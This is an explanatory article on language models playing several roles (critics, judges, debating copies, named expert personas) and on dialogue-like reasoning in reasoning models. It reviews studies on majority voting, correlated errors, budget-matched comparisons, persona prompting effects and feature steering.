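# Language models playing several roles: critics, advocates, judges and debaters in bounded tasks

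## How one language model is made to play several roles

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece is, picking one and adding it to the end. Since 2023 researchers have published well over a hundred designs in which such a model does several jobs on the same problem, such as writing a first answer, looking for mistakes in it, arguing for one side, or choosing between rival answers. Researchers hope the exchange will produce a better final answer than one attempt would. Whether it does, and whether the roles are the reason, depends on details that a phrase like "a team of AI experts" leaves out.

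A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. The prompt is the text that a person or a program supplies. The context is everything the model can read when it writes its next token, which includes the prompt and whatever it has written so far. A fresh run starts with none of the text from earlier runs unless someone pastes it in. Most systems pick each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, called sampled answers, on different runs. The temperature setting controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and repeated runs give much the same answer.

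Researchers mostly test these designs on bounded tasks, which have stated inputs, a limited number of steps and an output that someone can assess. Examples include answering an exam question, making a diagnosis from a fixed case file and scoring a finished essay. Open-ended work, such as running a hospital ward for a month, is not a bounded task.

### Three arrangements

Roles are least separated when the model writes all of them in a single response. For example, the prompt might ask for a discussion between a proposer and a critic, and the model writes both parts. Because the parts share one context, every token of the critic's part depends on the proposer's working, including its false starts, and the designer cannot withhold information from either role.

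Separate copies come next. A copy is its own run of the same model, with its own instructions and its own context, and an ordinary program passes text from one to another. People often call the copies "agents", which suggests more machinery than there usually is. The agents in a controlled study by Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, were just role-assigned runs of language models, with no tools or memory stores of their own. What each could read was a choice of the experimenter, and the choice mattered: the responses differed most from one another when no agent received another's text. (The measure was overlap in vocabulary, on comments about inflation data, so it says nothing about who was right.)

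The third arrangement uses different models, so the weights (the billions of numbers a model acquires in training) also differ, and perhaps some of the training text does too. The drawback is uneven quality, since a weak model also gets a vote.

Most multi-agent debate designs use several copies of one model. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies from 2023 to 2025 containing 151 distinct designs. Of these designs, 81.5% ran copies of one model and 27.8% mixed different models, with some trying both. The survey excludes single models reflecting on their own answers and one-way feedback without discussion, so it does not show how common those simpler set-ups are.

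### Roles and personas

A role is the job a model has in the procedure. A persona is an identity or character, such as "a cautious statistician", and it may or may not come with a distinct job.

In an invented example, the problem is to find what a customer pays for an $80 coat when the shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% sales tax. The proposer combines the two percentages into a 15% discount and answers $68. The critic, given the problem and that answer, objects that the tax applies to the reduced price of $60, so the tax is $6 and the total should be $66. The judge receives both texts, redoes the two steps and returns $66.

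Those are three roles and no personas. Telling the critic that it is a careful accountant would add a persona without changing its role. Three copies told to solve the problem as an accountant, a teacher and an engineer would have different personas but the same role.

Motger and colleagues make the same distinction between jobs and characters, and note that designers often blur it by assigning both together. Besides the debaters, 38.4% of the designs had a judge, 21.9% a summariser and 17.2% a leader who manages turns. Only 6.0% had a verifier to check facts or test code. A little over half gave participants different personas.

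The survey counts about a dozen such choices in any one design, so two papers on "debate" may report tests of rather different things. In 72.2% of designs, every participant could read every other participant's messages, and 86.1% passed messages on word for word. Some designs have the copies speak in turn, and others have them write simultaneously. Among designs that specified how the exchange ends, majority vote was the most common rule, at 46.4%.

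### Reasons to expect a benefit

One reason is that a model that goes wrong on its first attempt may reason differently on its second, and comparing the two can reveal the error. Another is that finding an error can be easier than avoiding it. A critic of the $68 answer only has to look at one bad step. The last reason is that copies can divide the work. If each reads a different part of a long file, their exchange can bring together facts that no single copy had in its context.

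The coat problem contains no information that could be split among the copies, and most test questions are like it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that when every copy receives the same material, the messages between them cannot add information about the answer. Discussion may still help, because a model does not extract everything from a question on the first reading and more tokens give it more chances to do so. But that benefit has to be compared with the benefit of using the same tokens in other ways.

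### Voting without any conversation

The simplest alternative to assigning roles is to have a model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, having the model write out its working on each attempt. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with one attempt to 74.4% with forty. The method requires answers that can be counted as the same or different, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but not essays.

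Condorcet published the arithmetic behind majority voting in 1785, for juries. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Three answers are all right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. A majority of three is therefore right 64.8% of the time, and the same calculation for a majority of nine gives about 73%. The right answer can also win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread over many values, the right one may still be the most common.

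Two assumptions carry all of this. The answers have to be independent, and the 0.6 has to hold on every question. An average of 0.6 could just as well come from a model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. If the right answer needs more than half the votes, the cases come out like this:

| Situation, each with 60% average accuracy | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
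|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.6 on every question | 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| Independent, 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on half | 60% | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| All copies right or wrong together | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The case in the middle row is not rare. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because voting greatly raised the chance of a right answer on a few questions.

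### Shared errors

The main reason to doubt that copies can correct one another is that they have the same weights and learned from the same text, as the bottom row of the table shows. If a model tends to add percentages together, the critic in the coat example may well do so too, in which case the judge will receive two texts that agree on $68.

In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.38, lower than the 78.54 from one ordinary call, because the runs misread scenes in the same ways. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for numerical estimates. Each guess has a random error and an error shared by all guesses on that question. Averaging many guesses cancels the random error but not the shared one.

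A standard formula gives the number of effective votes. If n voters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means always together, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. In an example from Nitarach (2026), *Model Capability Dominates*, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more voters can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

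One way to get more varied answers from copies of a model is to give them different instructions. Nitarach tried this on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, taking a vote over eight attempts at each. With identical prompts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three different mixtures of strategies, such as starting from small cases or working backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. Random sampling seems to have already supplied most of the useful variety, at least for this model.

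Using different models helps less than one would hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine worth only 2.18 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member alone scored 71.8%, while independent voters of the same quality would have reached roughly 94%. The label counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who often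 disagreed, so some of the shared error may be a shared reading of an ambiguous sentence. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used an answer key, and there a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Lower correlation between checkers' errors also helps less than it appears to. If two checkers each wrongly accept a quarter of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 6.3% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36 this rises to 13.0%, and at 0.26 to 11.1%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Joint acceptance of false claims was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and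 with a second kind of classifier it was slightly higher. The checkers' error rates mattered at least as much as their family.

A vote also cannot return a right answer that no member gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all missed the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics set, which caps the accuracy of any vote among them at 94.8%. Mixing models can still help. Among groups of similar quality, the one whose members failed on different questions did better.

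Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, can also repeat the same wrong answer across attempts. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two models on and off without changing their weights. With reasoning on, wrong answers to the same question coincided more often in all ten comparisons. The models also missed fewer questions, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On the main mathematics set, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off.

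### Matched budgets

If three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise, their final answer may be better than a single answer from the same model. The improvement could come from the roles, the conversation or the extra computation. Three copies writing twice make six calls to the model, while the single answer takes one. A fair test therefore gives both methods the same number of samples, tokens or calls.

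Counting calls understates how many tokens a debate uses, because after the first round each copy also has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate with K copies and T rounds uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r single answers with their prompts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer combined. For three copies and two rounds, that is 6 + 6r, which lies between 6 and 12 and equals 9 when the prompt and answer are equally long. A fair comparison is then a vote over nine independent answers.

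The conversation and the baseline it is compared with need not have exactly equal budgets. Showing that conversation helped requires a baseline with at least as large a budget, while a baseline that does equally well on a smaller budget is enough to show that it didn't.

Few published gains have been tested against a vote over independent samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported such a vote. The gain disappeared in 53 of the 123 when the system was compared with the vote. Most of those 53 gains were small enough to have been noise, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion should not be generalised to the whole field. The result is consistent with *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), in which one model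 with the same allowance of thinking tokens matched or beat multi-agent systems on multi-step questions. Most papers can't be checked this way because, as Motger and colleagues found, authors rarely report performance together with token use or running time.

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can still raise accuracy under any of three conditions: the copies hold different pieces of the evidence; something outside the models, such as a program that runs the code, accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones; or the participants are different models whose errors overlap less. Three copies of one model discussing the price of a coat meet none of these conditions.

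## Several named experts in one prompt

With a single prompt, a user can have a model make up a panel of experts, write what each would contribute and settle on an answer in one response. The method goes back to Solo Performance Prompting, which Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*.

### Solo Performance Prompting

The prompt is the same for every task. It opens with an instruction to identify the participants who can help and have them work together over several rounds, with critical comments, until they reach a solution. Two worked examples follow, then the task itself.

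In one example, the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 6, 12, 1 and 1. The leader of the panel, called "AI Assistant (you)", proposes (12 / (1 + 1)) × 6. The Math Expert calculates that this equals 36 and asks for another attempt. Two more proposals fail before the leader reaches 6 × (1 + 1) + 12. The other example is a poem about quantum computers, with a panel that includes a ten-year-old child who doesn't know the word "perplex".

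Given a new task, the model goes through three steps:

1. It lists participants who suit the task, always with the AI Assistant as leader.
2. It writes a contribution from each expert, with relevant facts or advice.
3. It writes the leader's draft, the experts' criticisms and a revised draft, and repeats this until no expert objects.

One task was to write a story that mentioned the last song on Jay Chou's second album. GPT-4 created a "Jay Chou Fan" character, used it to name the song before drafting, and used it again afterwards to check that the story included the title.

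Wang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In the trivia task, the model writes a story that works in the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and the score is the share of correct answers that appear in the text. In the Codenames task, the model gives a one-word hint for a few target words, and then has to pick out those words from a longer list using only the hint. The logic puzzles ask who lives in which house, given a set of clues. GPT-4 scored as follows:

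| Method | Trivia, 5 questions | Trivia, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.6% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 57.7% |
| Step-by-step working | 67.1% | 68.5% | 72.7% | 65.8% |
| Criticise own answer, then rewrite | 73.9% | 76.9% | 64.6% | 60.0% |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9% | 84.7% | 79.0% | 68.3% |

The gains on trivia are larger than the variation between runs. In three repeats of the five-question version, direct answers scored between 73.1% and 75.6%, and the expert panel scored between 79.8% and 80.8%.

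Still, these prompts differed in more than their personas. The panel prompt included two long demonstrations of finding and fixing mistakes, while the step-by-step prompt had no worked examples. The panel prompt also had the model list relevant facts before drafting. The experiment didn't compare the panel with a vote over several independent answers.

The two weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama2-13b-chat, did not benefit. Llama 2 often listed its participants and then stopped, as if it were the user's turn to write. Wang and colleagues compare this to how children begin pretend play only at two or three years old. They also give a plainer explanation, that the procedure requires a model that can follow long instructions.

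### Named experts against a generic one

One variant tested by Wang and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the names. It keeps the procedure and the demonstrations but allows only two participants, the AI Assistant and a plain "Expert". On average it did worse than the version with named experts on every task, and Wang and colleagues conclude that specific personas matter.

The detailed results suggest a different explanation for much of the gap. With the generic Expert, GPT-4 often stopped before giving an answer, especially when the prompt came with a standing instruction describing it as an AI assistant. In the five-question trivia task, 18 of 100 responses stopped early with that instruction. Without it, none did, and the scores were 79.6% for the generic Expert and 79.8% for the named experts.

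The logic puzzles show a similar pattern. The generic Expert scored 65.3% without the standing instruction, against 70.4% for named experts, but 15 of its 200 responses were unfinished. If those scored zero, the finished ones averaged 70.6%. This correction is rough because the unfinished puzzles may have been harder or easier than the rest. The named experts kept a small lead on ten-question trivia and a clear one on Codenames, where they scored 75.5% against 66.0%. The four unfinished Codenames games are too few to explain that gap. On trivia and puzzles, most of the gain over a direct answer seems to come from the procedure rather than from naming the experts.

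Longer descriptions of the experts didn't help either. When GPT-4 also wrote a profile for each participant, its average scores were slightly lower on all the tasks.

### Town Hall Debate Prompting

*Town Hall Debate Prompting* (Sandwar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turns the panel into a debate with a vote. Again in a single response, the model picks a set number of personas, writes three rounds in which they propose solutions and attack one another's, and then writes each persona's vote. The majority answer becomes the final answer.

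Sandwar and colleagues ran their test on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid of houses and their attributes. They used 200 grid puzzles and 200 multiple-choice questions. In more than 30 evaluations with between 2 and 15 personas, five personas worked best on the grids and seven on the multiple-choice questions. Picking the best number after so many tries on the same benchmark tends to inflate the result.

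Compared with step-by-step reasoning after one example, using five personas raised the share of grids that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved completely from 28.9% to 37.0%. The share rose from 22.3% to 24% for GPT-4o and fell from 18.5% to 14% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Claude's reported overall gain of 8.1 points is inconsistent with its gains of 2.3 points on easy puzzles and 4.5 on hard ones, because the overall gain on a fixed set of puzzles has to lie between those two numbers.

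GPT-4o improved most in the share of individual cells it filled in correctly, which rose from 36% under the ordinary prompt to 49% under the debate. Blank answers fell from 22.3% to 0.8%. If blanks count as zero, the share of correct cells on the puzzles it did answer rose only from about 46% to about 49%, so most of the gain came from answering more of the puzzles.

The vote is also weaker than one taken over separate runs, because the fifth persona votes after three rounds of argument and four other votes, all in the same context. Sandwar and colleagues note that the debate uses more tokens, but they did not compare it with independent runs using the same number of tokens.

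Their own demonstration shows that agreement can mean little in this format. In the worked example for multiple-choice puzzles, three personas called Logical Laura, Systematic Sam and Intuitive Ivy agree on an arrangement that breaks the puzzle's rules, and none of them points this out. They put a red roof on house 1, a blue roof on house 2 and the dog in house 3. The green roof has to be to the left of the yellow one, so house 3 is green and house 4 is yellow. The bird has to live next to the yellow roof, which means house 3, but the dog is already there.

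### Expert labels and right answers

A simpler test is to give the model one expert label instead of a panel. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version covering 30. They added text telling the model that it was an expert in the subject and should answer from its professional knowledge. The model had to reply with a single letter.

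| Model | MMLU-Redux, without and with label | MMLU, without and with label | MMLU subjects better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% → 75.4% | 75.6% → 75.4% | 27 / 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% → 76.7% | 78.2% → 78.2% | 28 / 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8% → 81.0% | 82.2% → 82.4% | 31 / 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% → 85.2% | 84.1% → 85.6% | 34 / 14 |
| Llama3-8B | 53.9% → 52.4% | 61.1% → 61.8% | 27 / 23 |
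| Mistral-7B | 45.8% → 46.7% | 58.8% → 58.9% | 25 / 25 |

No average moved by more than two points, and no subject improved for every model. In anatomy, the smallest Qwen model scored nine points lower with the label, while the 14B version scored one point higher. Within the Qwen family the benefit grows with size, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to larger models having a better grasp of what the named expert would know. That explanation is possible, but the trend comes from four models in one family.

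The language of the label could matter far more than whether there was a label at all. When Zhuang and colleagues wrote the label in Khmer and left the questions in English, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU-Redux fell to 24.9%, about what guessing among four options would give.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with experts in a moderately narrow field improving its results on 37% of tasks and harming none. But with very narrow specialists, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

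They also gave the models personas that should have made no difference, such as a name or a favourite colour. Some of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. That figure is for the worst persona in each group, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical name or colour. But it means any extra sentence may shift the score, so a difference between "expert in biology" and no persona can't automatically be put down to the expertise.

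*Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report from the Wharton business school, also concludes that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, cite it among several studies that found personas had small and unpredictable effects on benchmark scores.

### Expert labels and writing

Labels have a clearer effect on open-ended writing. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They mainly tested whether models work harder for rewards they appear to prefer, and found that these models did not. In a side test, they ended some prompts by calling the model "world-class" at the task and others by calling it "skilled".

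A panel of three AI judges, which could not see the prompts' endings, preferred the "world-class" version in 61.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The rate was highest for essays, at 74.4%, and was 60.8% for grant abstracts. It was about 55% for incident reports and translations, with margins of error that included 50%.

This is good evidence that a label can change how a text reads to an AI judge. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because neither version was compared with a prompt that had no persona. The only clear difference Zhou and Ackerman measured in the texts was that the "world-class" essays used about seven more rare words per thousand. They suspect that many smaller differences added up.

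In a separate comparison, they added a direct request for maximum effort, with no persona, and the judges preferred the result to that of an ordinary prompt 76.8% of the time. The two percentages can't be ranked against each other because they have different baselines, but the second does show that a model can produce better-rated work without a persona.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored separately the qualities that a single preference judgment combines. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert labels, and another model scored the answers out of five. With a plain expert label, depth rose from 3.64 to 3.82 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More detailed role prompts, chosen to fit each question, raised depth and lowered clarity further. These prompts made answers slightly better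 when the user wanted advice and worse when the user wanted an explanation, presumably because caveats and technical terms are less useful in an explanation.

Ji and colleagues found a larger effect. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and compared eight models' responses with and without the role. For six of the models, the role raised the judged depth of responses by 8 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. Llama 3.3 gained only one point and Claude Sonnet 4.6 none, so a stronger model doesn't always benefit more. The gains remained after controlling for response length.

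But every model became worse at following explicit instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or avoiding commas. The share of responses that obeyed all of them fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked this, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. It is less clear whether the roles made the content more correct, because the direction of the effect changed with the model doing the judging.

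### Style, effort and knowledge

A label such as "cardiologist" adds a few tokens to the context but does not change the model's weights. In the training text, cardiologists' writing tends to contain certain terms, warnings and named methods, so the label makes these more likely to appear. In one case from Ji and colleagues, the prompt requested code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" led the model to mention specific statistical techniques and the danger of giving too much fluid to patients with brain injuries. The added words could not have supplied this information, so the model must already have had it.

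A label can therefore improve an answer by leading the model to include information it could already produce but would otherwise have left out. It may also lead the model to write out more reasoning steps, which can help on hard problems. Neither effect helps much with a multiple-choice question that takes a one-letter reply, because the model either can or can't retrieve the relevant fact and has no room to write out steps. This may be why labels help very little on exams and more on essays.

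### Separating the persona from its instructions

In practice, personas usually come mixed with instructions. Zhuang and colleagues tried longer persona descriptions on seven subjects where the short label had lowered Qwen3-4B's scores. A loss of five points in business ethics became a gain of two, and the loss in anatomy shrank from nine points to four. But the longest anatomy prompt also listed the body's organ systems and told the model to analyse the question carefully, and either addition could have caused the improvement. Because the researchers had picked subjects with poor results, some recovery was also likely with almost any change of wording.

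A cleaner test would vary the persona and the instructions separately. For the trivia story, one prompt would give only the task, and a second would add "You are a film historian." A third would have no persona but would tell the model to list the relevant facts, write a draft, check each fact and revise. A fourth would combine the persona with those instructions. If the fourth scores no higher than the third, the persona has added nothing to the instructions. A fifth prompt with an irrelevant persona, such as someone whose favourite colour is green, would show how much any extra sentence changes the score.

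The equivalent comparison for a panel of experts keeps the rounds, the worked examples and the criticism, but replaces the experts' names with "Participant A" and "Participant B". The versions should have the same number of participants and equal token budgets. The generic-Expert variant of Solo Performance Prompting changed the number of participants.

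## Dialogue inside a reasoning model's own working

Reasoning models often write something like a panel discussion even when the prompt mentions no experts. Their working contains questions followed by answers, objections that begin with "Wait" or "But", and sudden changes of plan. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this is a simulated conversation between different perspectives, and that it helps explain why these models are more accurate than ordinary ones. If so, a user who asks for a critic or a panel in the prompt may be asking for something the model already does.

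### Counting conversational behaviour

Kim and colleagues took 8,262 problems from six benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, answered them, and so did four ordinary models with a prompt to write out their reasoning. The main comparisons are between close relatives: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read every response and counted four behaviours:

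- **Question and answer:** the working poses a question and then answers it.
- **Perspective shift:** it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- **Conflict of perspectives:** it disagrees with or corrects something, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- **Reconciliation:** it combines conflicting views into one.

Reasoning models write much more, and longer text has more room for all four behaviours. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the models problem by problem and adjusted for the logarithm of the word count. The adjusted gaps below are percentage-point differences in the share of responses that showed a behaviour more than once.

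| Behaviour | Average count, R1 / V3 | Adjusted gap | Average count, QwQ / Qwen-2.5 | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6.7 / 3.1 | 34.5 | 6.7 / 2.4 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 3.5 / 1.1 | 21.3 | 5.4 / 0.8 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 3.2 / 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.3 / 1.0 | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 2.0 / 0.6 | 19.1 | 2.5 / 0.4 | 34.4 |

Most of these gaps are large, but the one for conflict in DeepSeek-R1 is not, which fits poorly with a theory about internal debate. R1 averaged twice as many conflicts as V3, but the adjusted gap is only 1.2 points and its margin of error includes zero. R1's extra conflicts may come mostly from its longer working, although the adjusted measure is also rather coarse, since it treats two conflicts the same as twenty.

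The behaviours were also more common on harder problems. R1 averaged 6.0 conflicts on graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple true-or-false expressions. These averages are not adjusted for length, and the pattern has exceptions. R1 averaged 3.1 conflicts on the logic puzzles that Gemini rated easiest.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much the behaviours contribute to accuracy by fitting a statistical model with separate paths from model type to right answers. They report a total advantage of 26 points for the reasoning models. About 7 points pass through social behaviours, 1 more through social behaviours that encourage checking, and 6 through neither. They define the total as the sum of the paths, but the paths add up to only about 14 points, so it is hard to say what share the conversation explains. An essay on LessWrong, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, also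 points out that such an analysis can't prove causation.

### How many speakers there are

Gemini's counts of the four behaviours agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, scoring from 0.63 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The counts are therefore fairly repeatable, but the behaviours they measure may not be conversation.

One of the published examples comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In the published example, a small model tries four combinations of 3, 56, 66 and 44, and writes after each that the result is not 14. Gemini counted four questions with answers, four perspective shifts, four conflicts of perspectives and four verifications in this passage. A person working alone would write much the same thing while checking sums. This overlap between conversation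 and checking is also a problem for the path analysis, which treats them as separate influences on accuracy.

Gemini also divided each response among distinct perspectives, filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective and described its expertise. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from the study's charts that reasoning models averaged about 2.9 perspectives and ordinary models 1.4. The perspectives in reasoning models also differed more from one another in expertise and in most personality traits, especially neuroticism and agreeableness.

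However, the instructions to Gemini listed "wait", "but", corrections and moves from calculation to checking as signs of a new perspective, and required a boundary at each identifiable shift. Under those rules, one writer who does a sum and then checks it can count as two. In the Countdown example, the second "persona" contributes little beyond remarks like "We are still not finding a solution." Kim and colleagues treat "we" as a sign that the personas recognise themselves as a group, but "we" is also ordinary in mathematical writing.

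In a test on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, Gemini's estimate of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86). It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This is good evidence that Gemini can find the speakers in a text that has several, but a more relevant test would be how many it finds in one mathematician's rough notes.

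Another set of labels came from a 1950 scheme for studying small groups of people. Reasoning models scored far higher than ordinary ones on asking for information, expressing uncertainty, agreeing and disagreeing. But they showed solidarity and antagonism, the two roles that most clearly require another person, so rarely that the average count rounded to zero.

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* describes the evidence that dialogue helps reasoning as strong, but gives three accounts of what is happening inside the model that all fit the results. The model may have learned that certain phrases are useful, it may represent several reasoning entities that exchange ideas, or it may combine hypotheses in a way that happens to read like a conversation. Kim and colleagues also decline to choose between a simulated group and a single mind simulating one.

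### Steering a feature linked to surprise

Two experiments go beyond correlation. One changes a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it produces as it processes text. Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. They searched 32,768 features in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and chose one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They then added this feature's pattern to the activations at every token while the model solved 1,024 Countdown problems.

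Adding the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Adding it also increased all four conversational behaviours and produced about six more verifications per response.

This shows that the feature affects accuracy on Countdown. It is less clear whether conversation is the reason, because steering also changes how the model searches. In a published example, the unsteered model writes one short paragraph and uses 2.5 and 1.5, which it was not given. The steered model tries one combination after another until it finds a valid answer. Persistence helps on Countdown because the model can check each attempt with simple arithmetic. The two accuracy figures are not adjusted for length, and a useful comparison would have been an unsteered model made to work for just as long. *Oops, Wait* (2026) cites earlier work that used the word "wait" to extend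 a model's reasoning, and a report that removing such words can improve efficiency in some settings.

Kim and colleagues also steered 300 randomly chosen features that lean towards conversation and 300 that don't, using 16 problems for each. The conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than the others. This supports a link between accuracy and conversational text in general, but the effect is small compared with the 27.7 points from the surprise feature. Most of that larger effect must come from something more specific, perhaps a tendency to stop and reconsider.

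### Training on dialogue or monologue

The other experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of text that earned a reward more likely. Correct answers accounted for 90% of the reward and correct format for 10%, and conversation earned nothing. Over 250 training steps on Countdown, the accuracy of a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, rose from near zero to about 58%. Conflicts and question-and-answer exchanges became more frequent. Perspective shifts rose until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased.

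To test whether dialogue helps, Kim and colleagues trained some models on worked examples before the reinforcement learning began. One version learned from dialogues between two, three or four personas, and another from monologues that solved the same problems correctly. There were 500 training examples in each format. The accuracies during the later training were:

| Model and training step | Dialogue examples first | Monologue examples first |
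|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* reports that Qwen without any examples had reached only 6% at step 40. So most of the early advantage came from having examples of either kind, and dialogue added another ten points.

Kim and colleagues write in the main text that dialogue leads to higher final accuracy, but they report in the caption to the training curves that both versions eventually converge. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* reads the curves as showing convergence for Qwen but not for Llama. On that reading, dialogue made Qwen learn faster without making it noticeably better in the end, and gave Llama an advantage that lasted through the 250 training steps.

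The examples also differed in more than the number of speakers. In a number theory dialogue that Kim and colleagues print, one persona wrongly rejects a pair of factors, and the other points out the mistake. The matching monologue goes straight to the answer, so only the dialogue trains a model on an error and its correction. In another printed dialogue, three personas take turns describing the steps of a single solution and never disagree. A third version, in which one voice makes and corrects the same mistakes, would help separate the benefit of dialogue from the benefit of seeing corrections.

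In a further test of whether the benefit carries over to other tasks, models that had learned from Countdown dialogues were then trained to judge 23,299 political claims. They improved faster than models with no prior examples. The test included no models that had learned from monologues, so any worked examples might have had the same effect.

### Better reasoning without "wait"

Large gains from reinforcement learning do not require conversational wording. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in almost 2.4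 million tokens. Its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not replace "wait".

The word usually came from training data. Of 14 models that did not use it before training on written-out reasoning, 13 used it afterwards. Reinforcement learning sometimes made it more frequent in models that already used it. In one version of the open model OLMo-3, it rose from about 5 to 13 uses per thousand tokens.

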